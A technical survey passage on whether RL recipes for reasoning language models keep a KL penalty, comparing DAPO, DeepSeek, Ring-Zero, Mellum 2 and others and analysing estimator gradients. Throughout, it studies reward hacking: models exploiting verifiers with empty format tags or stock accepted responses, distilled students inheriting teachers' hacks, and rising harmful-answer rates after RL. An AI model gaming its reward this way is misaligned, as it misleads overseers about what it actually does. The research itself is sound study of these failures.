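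Four days after *DAPO*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The researchers also set β to zero throughout. They justified this more specifically than the DAPO team had, arguing that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves. Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation, and they thought it might improve results.

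*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used PPO with no KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. The reward was 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, without even the format reward that DeepSeek had used. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and reported that training was stable without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They updated the policy only once on each batch of samples, so every update used responses from the current policy. This may have contributed to the stability.

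Mistral's *Magistral* paper followed in June 2025 and cited all three projects. Mistral removed the penalty because the policy "diverges substantially regardless" under GRPO and because it didn't think keeping a reference model justified the extra compute. Without a reference model, a developer can't measure divergence during training and has no KL figure unless it later scores saved responses under the starting model.

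Other researchers' summaries suggest that many developers also dropped the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists Skywork-OR1, MiMo and SRPO among the recipes without a KL loss, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept one. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

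By May 2026, some developers regarded dropping the KL penalty as settled practice. *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Kojic and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0 and wrote that recent large open systems had "converged on omitting this term", citing DAPO, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 among others. They omitted the penalty well beyond mathematics, which made up about a quarter of the training prompts. The rest covered code, tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They say a program could check every answer unambiguously, but their reward system also included a language model that graded free-form text.

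JetBrains trained one version of Mellum 2 to answer briefly, without writing out its reasoning. In an early run, this version began to reason at length in the middle of its answers, with phrases such as "But wait" and "let me check". A KL penalty towards the starting model would have discouraged this drift if that model rarely wrote that way. JetBrains instead reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, maths responses contained an average of 7.3 of them without this rule and 0.6 with it.

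A targeted rule can correct only the changes that developers notice and decide to penalise. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the brief version's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.4 per cent before reinforcement learning to 23.1 per cent afterwards. None of the six subject areas in its training covered safety, so the reward did little to preserve its refusals. The figures don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the rise.

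### Ring-Zero: a penalty first, then none

At about the same time, a much larger project by Ant Group and Renmin University kept the penalty for its first stage. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model with a trillion parameters in three stages of reinforcement learning, with a round of imitation between the first and second.

In the first stage they used a β of 0.0001. Every 400 steps they replaced the reference model, which they call frozen, with the latest version of the policy, as DeepSeek had done. The maximum response length doubled every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000, so the reference model had changed about eight times before the policy could write its longest responses. If the policy diverged from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the penalty on a full-length response would be about 0.07 standard deviations of reward,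 a tenth of the penalty for R1-Zero at the same length.

The researchers considered even this small penalty essential for stability. When they trained a 104-billion-parameter model without it, the reward eventually crashed.

After the first stage, they sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one and had the model cut the parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these solutions. This gave them a new starting model that wrote more concisely and had not been through the long first stage. It could still have inherited faults from that stage, because the filtering removed only the faults that the correctness check or the model's own review caught.

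The second stage had no KL penalty. Tang and colleagues argued that the new model was already a strong starting point and that a penalty would needlessly restrict exploration. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 88.1 to 92.5 per cent during this stage. The third stage, which taught the model to match the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, also had no penalty.

Tang and colleagues used a KL penalty early in training, when rules checked the answers. Later, as the problems became harder and correct answers could take more forms, they switched to a language model that compared each response with a known answer. The final training used this model without a penalty. This is surprising if the purpose of the penalty is to prevent reward hacking, since the language model might be fooled. But they used the penalty to keep training stable, and didn't present it as protection against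 a flawed reward.

ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA, also kept a KL penalty and reset the reference model during long runs. Ackermann and colleagues took their resets from ProRL.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: different penalties for different subjects

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term in the GRPO objective and corrects its estimator. DeepSeek found that different subjects benefited from different penalty strengths, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results. The report doesn't give the coefficients used.

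A single KL coefficient might not suit every subject in the model's training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents, along with models for writing and answering general questions. It trained one combined model on their outputs, then ran a single stage of reinforcement learning covering reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Rewards for reasoning and agent tasks came from rules that checked the outcome, with added rewards or penalties for length and consistent use of one language. For general tasks, a language model scored each response against criteria written for that prompt. The usual argument for a KL penalty applies much more strongly to this language-model judge than to a program that checks a number, but the same run used rewards from both.

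DeepSeek also changed how it scales rewards, which affects the penalty's relative strength. R1's recipe divided rewards by their standard deviation, while V3.2's only subtracts the average. With rewards of 0 or 1, the gap between the scaled rewards for correct and incorrect answers was at least 2 in R1 and is exactly 1 in V3.2. If everything else stayed the same, a β of 0.001 would restrain V3.2 at least twice as strongly as it restrained R1.

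V3.2 also used KL divergence as a filter, separately from the penalty. DeepSeek generated a large batch of responses and then updated the policy several times, so by the later updates the policy differed from the version that had generated the responses. DeepSeek left a response out of the update if it had a negative advantage and its tokens had become too unlikely under the current policy. Because the filter compares the current policy with that recent version, it can improve stability without limiting how far the policy eventually moves from the starting model.

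### DeepSeek-V4: divergence from specialist teachers

DeepSeek again trained the specialists for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with GRPO, using settings close to those in its earlier work. The report gives no KL coefficient, but it mentions reference models, which suggests that at least some of this training still included a penalty. To combine the specialists, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that its teachers, here more than ten specialists, would assign to each next token.

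For teachers $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N$ with weights $w_i$, the student $\pi$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i).$$

The KL terms in V4's distillation have a different role from an RLHF penalty, which would hold the policy at its starting point if there were no reward. The distillation has no separate reward, and the KL terms themselves move the student. They pull it towards models that reinforcement learning has already changed, and so towards any bad behaviour those models have learned.

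The formula can be simplified to show where the student would end up. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights, and define a weighted geometric average of the teachers,

$$\bar\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(y)^{w_i/W},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs and substituting gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = W\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) - W\log Z.$$

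The last term doesn't depend on the student, so the best student is $\bar\pi$ itself.

Suppose two specialists are identical except that on a certain coding task, the coding specialist hacks half the time and the mathematics specialist hacks once in a million attempts. A student that matches their equally weighted geometric average would hack about 0.1 per cent of the time, because the mathematics specialist's very low probability pulls the average down. But DeepSeek says the student learns from the specialist relevant to each task. If only the coding specialist has any weight on coding problems, the best student also hacks half the time.

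A student might not learn a rarer hack from its teacher. As with a KL penalty, the loss is averaged over the student's own responses, so it rises little when the student fails to copy something the teacher seldom does. A student that never hacks but otherwise matches its teacher has a divergence of only 0.01 nats if the teacher hacks 1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.69 nats if the teacher hacks half the time. Distillation should therefore put much more pressure on the student to copy a frequent hack than a rare one.

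V4's student minimises its divergence from actual specialists, much as KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the policy's divergence from an ideal policy $\pi^*$. If a specialist had reached its own $\pi^*$, a student that copied it perfectly would have the same hack fraction.

Earlier distillation methods usually estimated the divergence using only the token the student sampled at each position. DeepSeek found these estimates too noisy, so it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 at each position. This makes the student copy both the good and bad behaviour of the teacher more faithfully.

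V4's rewards also complicate the old argument for staying near the starting model. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, replacing a reward model that gave only a score. DeepSeek trains the policy's judging and answering together by reinforcement learning, so the judge changes as the policy does. It may therefore no longer be most reliable near the fixed reference model, where the policy began.

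### The recipes side by side

The leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the KL settings of their reasoning models, so a comparison of reasoning recipes covers only developers who release their models or methods. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, concealed key technical details. OpenAI and Anthropic had been more open about RLHF.

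| Recipe | Date | β | Reference resets | Tasks and reward | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | 0.04 | only in an iterative variant | maths; trained reward model | – |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025, later revised | 0.001 | every 400 steps | maths, code and logic; rules, with reward models for general prompts at the end | resets balance exploration and stability |
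| *DAPO* | March 2025 | no KL term | – | maths; rules | long reasoning moves far from the start anyway |
| Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | 0 | – | maths; rules | a verifier stays accurate; saves memory and computation |
| Hu and colleagues, Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | no KL term | – | maths and reasoning; rules | training is stable without it |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | no KL term | – | reasoning tasks | policy diverges anyway; reference model costs computation |
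| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | late 2025 | varies by subject, no figures | not given | reasoning and agents, by rules; general tasks, by a language model | subjects benefit from different strengths |
| Kojic and colleagues, Mellum 2 | May 2026 | 0 | – | code, maths, tools and others; mostly programs | other large open systems omit it |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialists | June 2026 | close to earlier settings, no figure | not given | many subjects; rules and a language model | – |
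| Tang and colleagues, Ring-Zero, stage 1 | 2026 | 0.0001 | every 400 steps | maths; rules at first | stops the policy drifting too far |
| Same, stages 2 and 3 | 2026 | no KL term | – | maths; a language model in later training | a penalty would restrict exploration |

Most of the developers in the table dropped the penalty, but DeepSeek still had it in late 2025, and Ant Group needed it for the first stage of a trillion-parameter run. Kojic and colleagues therefore overstated the agreement when they wrote that large open systems had converged on dropping it. DeepSeek and Ant Group both reset the reference model during training in the runs since 2025 for which they published coefficients. Unlike the main RLHF recipes, none of the recipes since 2025 that give a coefficient keeps the policy close to a single fixed starting model throughout training.

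The trend towards removing the penalty is strongest in mathematics. The three recipes from March 2025 trained mainly on maths problems with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek kept the penalty in other domains but found that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. The subject doesn't explain every choice, though. JetBrains dropped the penalty for tool use and instruction following too, while Ant Group used one for mathematics.

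The kind of starting model doesn't explain the difference either. ByteDance and StepFun dropped the penalty while DeepSeek and Ant Group kept it, though all four trained directly from pretrained models. Model size doesn't explain it. DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Mellum 2 dropped the penalty for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, but Light-R1, Logic-RL and ProRL kept one for small models too. Among larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and both sizes of Ring-Zero had a penalty for at least part of their training, while GLM-4.5 and Qwen3, whose largest versions have hundreds of billions of parameters, appear among the models without one.

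## Why was the penalty dropped, and do the experiments support the reasons?

Developers who dropped the KL penalty gave four reasons: long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway, a rule-based reward leaves little to hack, the reference model uses memory and computation, and the penalty slows learning. Experiments support the last reason best, at least for strong penalties and reference models that never change. They don't show that training works without any penalty, and several runs collapsed when researchers removed it. Much of the evidence is hard to interpret because GRPO's version of the penalty doesn't follow the gradient of the KL divergence it is meant to limit.

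### Long reasoning and distance from the start

DAPO correctly observes that training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point, but this doesn't show that the model must move that far to improve. Without a penalty, a model can also drift because nothing discourages it. By Dymetman's formula, if the starting model passes the verifier one time in 10,000, a policy that always passes needs to diverge from it by only 9.2 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. Real training uses more than this minimum, and how much more depends on the training method as well as the task.

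In some experiments, a penalty did hinder training. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that a penalty significantly limited how much longer responses grew during training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes ablations, experiments that change one part of a recipe at a time, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs. The survey reports that with a KL loss, the divergence soon fell towards zero and accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off. The penalty in that run was strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model.

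NVIDIA's ProRL ran into a similar problem but kept the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that training stalled after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference model came to dominate the objective. Resetting the reference model and clearing the optimiser's stored state allowed training to continue. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same remedy and reports that a KL penalty was more reliable than DAPO's changes or an adjusted sampling temperature at keeping the policy's outputs varied.

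The obstacle was therefore a fixed reference model combined with a penalty too strong for a long run. Resetting the reference model removes this obstacle, but the penalty then no longer limits the model's total distance from its starting point.

### What a rule-based reward leaves to hack

The Dr. GRPO paper claims that a verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves, but this is an assumption about the verifier, not a finding about KL. None of the ablations described here compared the rate of reward hacking with and without a KL penalty.

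The assumption also fails for some simple rules. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL, a model that takes video as well as text, to answer questions about the size and layout of rooms. In some runs, the prompt told the model to write down what it observed before answering, and a format rule rewarded responses with the right structure. Some responses satisfied the rule with an empty pair of tags followed by an answer. The researchers then added a reward for length, and some responses earned it with extra tags that contained no useful reasoning. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, and this very small penalty did not prevent either trick.

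*DAPO* uses a rule-based reward to avoid reward hacking, but does not give this as its reason for dropping the KL penalty. Even a perfect verifier would make the penalty redundant only for preventing reward hacking. Developers also use it to keep training stable and to preserve the model's existing abilities.

### The cost of the reference model

Keeping a reference model takes memory and computation, but less than training a second model would. The reference model only scores tokens that the policy has already written, so it needs no gradients or optimiser state. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so scoring a batch adds about a third to the computation of one update on it. Generating the responses takes no extra computation, and the scores can be reused for several updates.

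Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, keep only one model in GPU memory during an update. Their reference is a recent version of the policy that generated the responses, so they can store its probabilities in advance. They replace the reference after a set number of steps, or when the average divergence per token passes a target. The saving depends on this choice of reference, because a developer who wants to limit the distance from the original model still has to run that model on every new response.

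### Does the penalty slow learning?

A strong penalty clearly does. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on 7,300 maths problems, either with no penalty or with GRPO's usual form of the penalty at a β of 0.5. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six maths tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Model | Test | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.5 |
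|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | maths | 19.0 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| 7B | general | 15.4 | 54.1 | 25.5 |
| 1.5B | maths | 16.0 | 31.3 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B | general | 3.3 | 28.7 | 8.3 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, the KL penalty removed nearly half of the gain in maths and a larger share of the gain in general reasoning. That coefficient is 500 times the one DeepSeek used for R1, so these runs provide little evidence about the penalties that reasoning recipes dropped.

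*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested lower values, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with KL coefficients (β) of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Accuracy fell as β rose for both models, on maths and on science questions outside the training data. This fits DeepSeek's later remark that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. But even 0.05 is large compared with the coefficients in recent recipes, and the responses were at most 1,024 tokens long.

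### Runs that collapsed without a penalty

Training sometimes needed a KL penalty to work at all, even if only a very small one. When Liao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to zero, the format reward collapsed. Setting β to 0.0001 prevented this, and the 2-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of spatial questions then rose from 23.3 to 35.4 per cent.

The effect of such a small coefficient is surprising. One possible explanation is that GRPO provides no reward signal once all of a policy's responses fail, which leaves the penalty as the only term contributing a gradient. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, so even a weak penalty can then change the policy substantially. Liao and colleagues suggest instead that the need for a penalty may be specific to visual-spatial problems.

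In *KairosVL*, Si, Pei and colleagues (2026) got the best results by using the penalty in the first round of training and removing it in the second. They trained Qwen2.5VL-7B to interpret charts of data over time. The first round taught it to recognise simple features such as noise, repeating patterns and outliers, and the second covered harder questions that combined a chart with written context. Using the penalty in the first round only consistently beat using it in both rounds or in neither. They argue that the penalty kept the model from over-specialising on the narrow early tasks, and that removing it later let the model explore longer chains of reasoning. They didn't try a penalty in the second round only, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. Ant Group also used the penalty only in the first round for Ring-Zero.

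Old samples also seem to make training unstable. Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the responses come from a version several updates behind. *A Comedy of Estimators* tests this with a lag setting of 10. Runs without a penalty were unstable on maths and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a β of 0.005, two of the four versions of the penalty kept training stable. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was stable without a penalty, used only fresh samples.

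*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports a collapse at β = 0, in small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each sequence. Their error rose during training. But the penalty there measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the responses, and it limited how far repeated updates on one batch could move the model. The result is therefore not evidence for keeping a model close to its starting point.

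| Experiment | Model and task | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, maths and reasoning | – | penalty restricted response length |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths and code | – | accuracy levelled off with a penalty |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, maths | 0 and 0.5 | much higher accuracy without a penalty |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, fresh samples | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 0.05 to 1 | accuracy fell as β rose |
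| Same, old samples | Qwen2.5-7B, maths; Qwen3-4B, Countdown | 0 and 0.005 | unstable without a penalty |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, spatial questions on video | 0 and 0.0001 | collapsed without a penalty |
| Si and colleagues | Qwen2.5VL-7B, charts | on or off in each round | best with a penalty in the first round only |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | small models trained from scratch | 0 and 0.04 | collapsed without a penalty towards the sampling policy |

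### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

For a sampled response $y$, let $x = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, where $x$ now stands for a ratio and not for the prompt. The three common estimators of the KL divergence are

$$k_1 = -\log x, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log x)^2, \qquad k_3 = x - 1 - \log x.$$

$k_1$ is the standard log-ratio. Its average over the policy's responses is exactly the KL divergence, but it is noisy and negative for some responses. $k_3$ adds $x - 1$, which averages to zero because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = 1$. This makes every term nonnegative and usually reduces the noise when the two models are close, which is why GRPO uses $k_3$. The average of $k_2$ only approximates the KL divergence.

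Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the value can give the wrong gradient. When the policy changes, the average of any estimator $k$ changes in two ways:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The term for each response changes, and so does how often the policy writes that response. If the estimator is in the loss, the software differentiates it on a fixed set of samples and captures only the change in the terms. If the estimator is in the reward, as in PPO, training captures only the change in how often each response appears. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is

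$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\log x\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives exactly this gradient. Putting an estimator in the loss replaces the multiplier $-\log x$ with the estimator's derivative with respect to $\log\pi$, which is 1 for $k_1$, $-\log x$ for $k_2$ and $1 - x$ for $k_3$.

An example with only two possible responses, A and B, shows the difference. The reference model writes each half the time, while the policy writes A 90 per cent of the time. The last column gives how fast the penalty appears to rise with the log-odds of A.

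| Estimator in the loss | Term for A | Term for B | Average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Correct value | | | 0.37 | 0.20 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ give the right divergence but the wrong gradient, while $k_2$ gives the right gradient but the wrong divergence. Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds only noise, with no pull towards the reference model. With $k_3$, the pull is twice as strong as it should be, and nine-tenths of it comes from response B, which the policy generates one time in ten.

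With $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is that of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, in which the two models have swapped places. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's own responses, the average of $(1-x)\nabla\log\pi$ is $-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which is the gradient of the forward KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that GRPO's penalty minimises this forward version at each token.

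The swap matters for reward hacking. Suppose a hack depends on one choice, which the reference model makes one time in a million and the policy now makes half the time. The usual KL divergence for that choice is 6.2 nats, and it would be 13.1 nats if the reference model made the choice one time in a trillion. The forward KL is 0.69 nats in both cases. It mainly penalises the policy for no longer writing what the reference model wrote, and barely depends on how strange the new behaviour is. The original argument for the penalty, that it discourages strange text, is therefore much weaker for GRPO's version.

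### Samples from an older policy

A second error appears when the responses come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If the older policy wrote B 40 per cent of the time and the current one writes it 10 per cent of the time, B appears four times too often in the samples. Multiplying each term by the importance weight $w = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, which is 0.25 for B, corrects this. GRPO applies this kind of weight to the reward but not to the KL term, as Zhang and colleagues and Liu, Liu and colleagues both point out.

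*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies $k_3$ by the importance weight, which corrects both errors at once. The weight also depends on the policy, so differentiating the product with respect to $\log\pi$ gives

$$w\,k_3 + w\,(1 - x) = -w\log x.$$

The extra terms cancel, leaving the correct multiplier with the correct weight. This works even on the first update, when $w$ equals 1.

DeepSeek made the change because the old version could destabilise training. If a sampled token has become 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the correct multiplier is −6.9, but $k_3$ in the loss gives −999. DeepSeek explains that such updates add noise, which accumulates and degrades later samples. DeepSeek's correction works token by token, so it still omits an early token's effect on the divergence of later tokens.

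### What the correction changed

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, $k_1$ and $k_3$ were each placed in the reward or the loss, and training on fresh samples was reliable in only two of the four combinations. $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. $k_1$ in the loss was unstable at coefficients of 0.3 and 1 for Qwen, and at every coefficient except 0.1 for Llama. With four updates per batch, $k_1$ in the loss made Qwen's training collapse at every coefficient.

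GRPO's $k_3$ in the loss was stable, but PPO's older $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its scores were higher by these relative amounts:

| Model | Maths | College science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The researchers also put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient on fresh samples. This too did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone, whether the estimator was $k_1$ or $k_3$.

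Liu, Liu and colleagues found that, at β = 0.5, the correct gradient from $k_2$ kept the 7-billion-parameter model closer to its reference than $k_3$ did, with steadier training. But average maths accuracy was lower, at 29.6 per cent with $k_2$ against 31.4 per cent with $k_3$. With $k_1$ in the loss, accuracy was 41.8 per cent, practically the same as with no penalty, as the mathematics predicts. A developer who mistakenly put $k_1$ in the loss could easily conclude that the penalty was harmless but useless.

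The ICLR 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports the highest scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on DAPO's maths problems for 400 steps. One of their methods, which used a correctly weighted KL term, ended at 57.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 50.7 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 54.4 and 44.7 for DAPO and 37.5 and 33.5 for GRPO. The method also used DAPO's way of selecting problems, changed the clipping and updated the reference model during training. These results show that a model can reach high accuracy with a KL penalty, but the main comparison has no run of the same method without the KL term, so it can't show whether the penalty raised the scores.

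Some early judgments against the penalty were therefore based on a faulty version of it. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO teams removed GRPO's penalty, which used $k_3$ in the loss with no importance weight. Correcting it might have changed their view of its stability, but probably not their view of strong penalties, since accuracy also fell with rising β under the correct gradient. ProRL used $k_2$ in the loss, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues, so the wrong gradient of $k_3$ can't explain why its training stalled before it introduced resets.

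### Forgetting

Developers also use the penalty to preserve abilities that the new training doesn't reward. RLHF experiments gave limited support for this use. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and finds that larger ones partly reduced forgetting. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after training gave a much better balance between alignment and forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues had failed to recover InstructGPT's benchmark losses by raising the coefficient.

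Staying close to a reference model preserves its faults as well as its abilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that training without a penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 18.2 to 81.7 per cent, while training with GRPO's penalty raised it only to 29.6 per cent. Most questions on that test have four options, so the starting score was below chance. Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, which the penalty made harder.

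*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, tries to separate the two. It splits the forward KL into three parts. Let $Z$ be the probability that a model answers correctly, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its distributions over correct and incorrect responses. Then

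$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,Z) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^+) + (1 - Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^-),$$

where the first term on the right compares only how often the two models are correct. That term holds accuracy down near the reference model's, and the last one preserves its particular mistakes. The proposed penalty, CoKL, keeps only the comparison between correct responses.

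Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 8 per cent of the time and by geometry 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the same 4:1 ratio of algebra to geometry has a CoKL penalty of zero. Its ordinary KL divergence from the reference is 2.3 nats, and its forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to the reference's failures.

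The researchers prove that either full KL penalty leaves the best policy short of perfect accuracy, whereas CoKL doesn't. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the direction of the KL divergence. In the earlier example, where the reference model passes 11 per cent of the time, the best policy at a β of 0.04 almost never fails under the ordinary penalty but fails 3.5 per cent of the time under the forward penalty, which GRPO's loss resembles. So the wrong gradient may account for some of the lost accuracy that developers blamed on the penalty.

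CoKL samples answers from the reference model before training and keeps those that the verifier accepts. Training then compares the policy's accepted answers with this stored set, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. In continual-training experiments at several model sizes, CoKL balanced new and old abilities better than existing penalties did. But CoKL treats any answer the verifier accepts as correct, so if one in 11 of the stored answers is an undetected hack, it will pull the policy towards keeping that proportion.

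## What restrains a model trained without the penalty?

With β at zero and a verifier that gives 1 or 0, the training objective depends only on how often the verifier accepts the policy's responses. A policy that always exploits the verifier successfully gets the same maximum score as one that always solves the problem. The outcome of a run therefore depends on its starting model, its samples, the size of its steps and when it stops. These can restrain a model considerably, but none of them limits how far the model can move in total from where it started, and they can favour hacks as easily as correct answers.

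### When every accepted policy ties

In the earlier example, the reference model answers a prompt correctly 10 per cent of the time, produces an accepted hack 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. The table compares three policies that always pass the verifier. The first, the *filtered model*, is the reference model with its rejected responses removed.

| Policy | Reward | Divergence | Objective at β = 0 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
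|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model (9.1% hacks) | 1 | 2.2 nats | 1 | 0.9978 |
| Always correct | 1 | 2.3 nats | 1 | 0.9977 |
| Always hacks | 1 | 4.6 nats | 1 | 0.9954 |

The three policies score equally at β = 0. Dymetman shows that the filtered model scores higher than any fixed alternative once β is small enough but still above zero, because it always passes and has the lowest divergence of any policy that does. Setting β to zero before comparing the policies removes this preference for the filtered model.

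The preference is also very weak. At β = 0.001, the filtered model beats the policy that always hacks by only 0.0024, so a gain of a quarter of a percentage point in the pass rate would outweigh it. So if the network can't represent the filtered model exactly, the best policy it can represent may pass slightly more often but be very different from the filtered model.

Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a string if its first and last symbols match, but the policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. The starting model passes about 35 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it writes 000 97 per cent of the time. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six other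 valid strings. A policy that could use both earlier symbols was able to represent the filtered model, but it also collapsed at small values of β because of the path that training took.

This example contains no hacks, but the same mechanism could favour them, because writing one stock response reliably is easier for a network than solving many different problems.

### Learning from the model's own samples

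Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths for 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, or about 1.6 million responses in total. A hack that the policy produced at a constant rate of one in a million responses would have an 81 per cent chance of appearing at least once in such a run. At one in a billion, the chance would be 0.16 per cent.

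But a hack that appears only once can have a large effect. If it is the only accepted response in a group of 16, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each accepted response when half the group passes. Because the samples come from the current policy, a hack that training has made more likely also appears more often in the next batch.

In some conditions, learning from its own samples leads a policy to the filtered model without any penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this by treating training as a repeated procedure:

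1. Sample responses from the current policy and discard the rejected ones. The rest follow a filtered version of that policy.
2. Fit the policy to the remaining responses as closely as the network allows.
3. Repeat with the new policy.

The procedure converges to the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting policy among those whose outputs are always accepted. The proof requires the possible policies to form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't. It also requires the fitting errors in step 2 to have a finite sum over the whole run, but an ordinary gradient update moves only a little way towards the fit.

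An appendix by Li and colleagues shows what small gradient steps do instead. Suppose each response has its own adjustable parameter. If two accepted responses have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the policy passes at a rate $V$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} \;\propto\; (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V).$$

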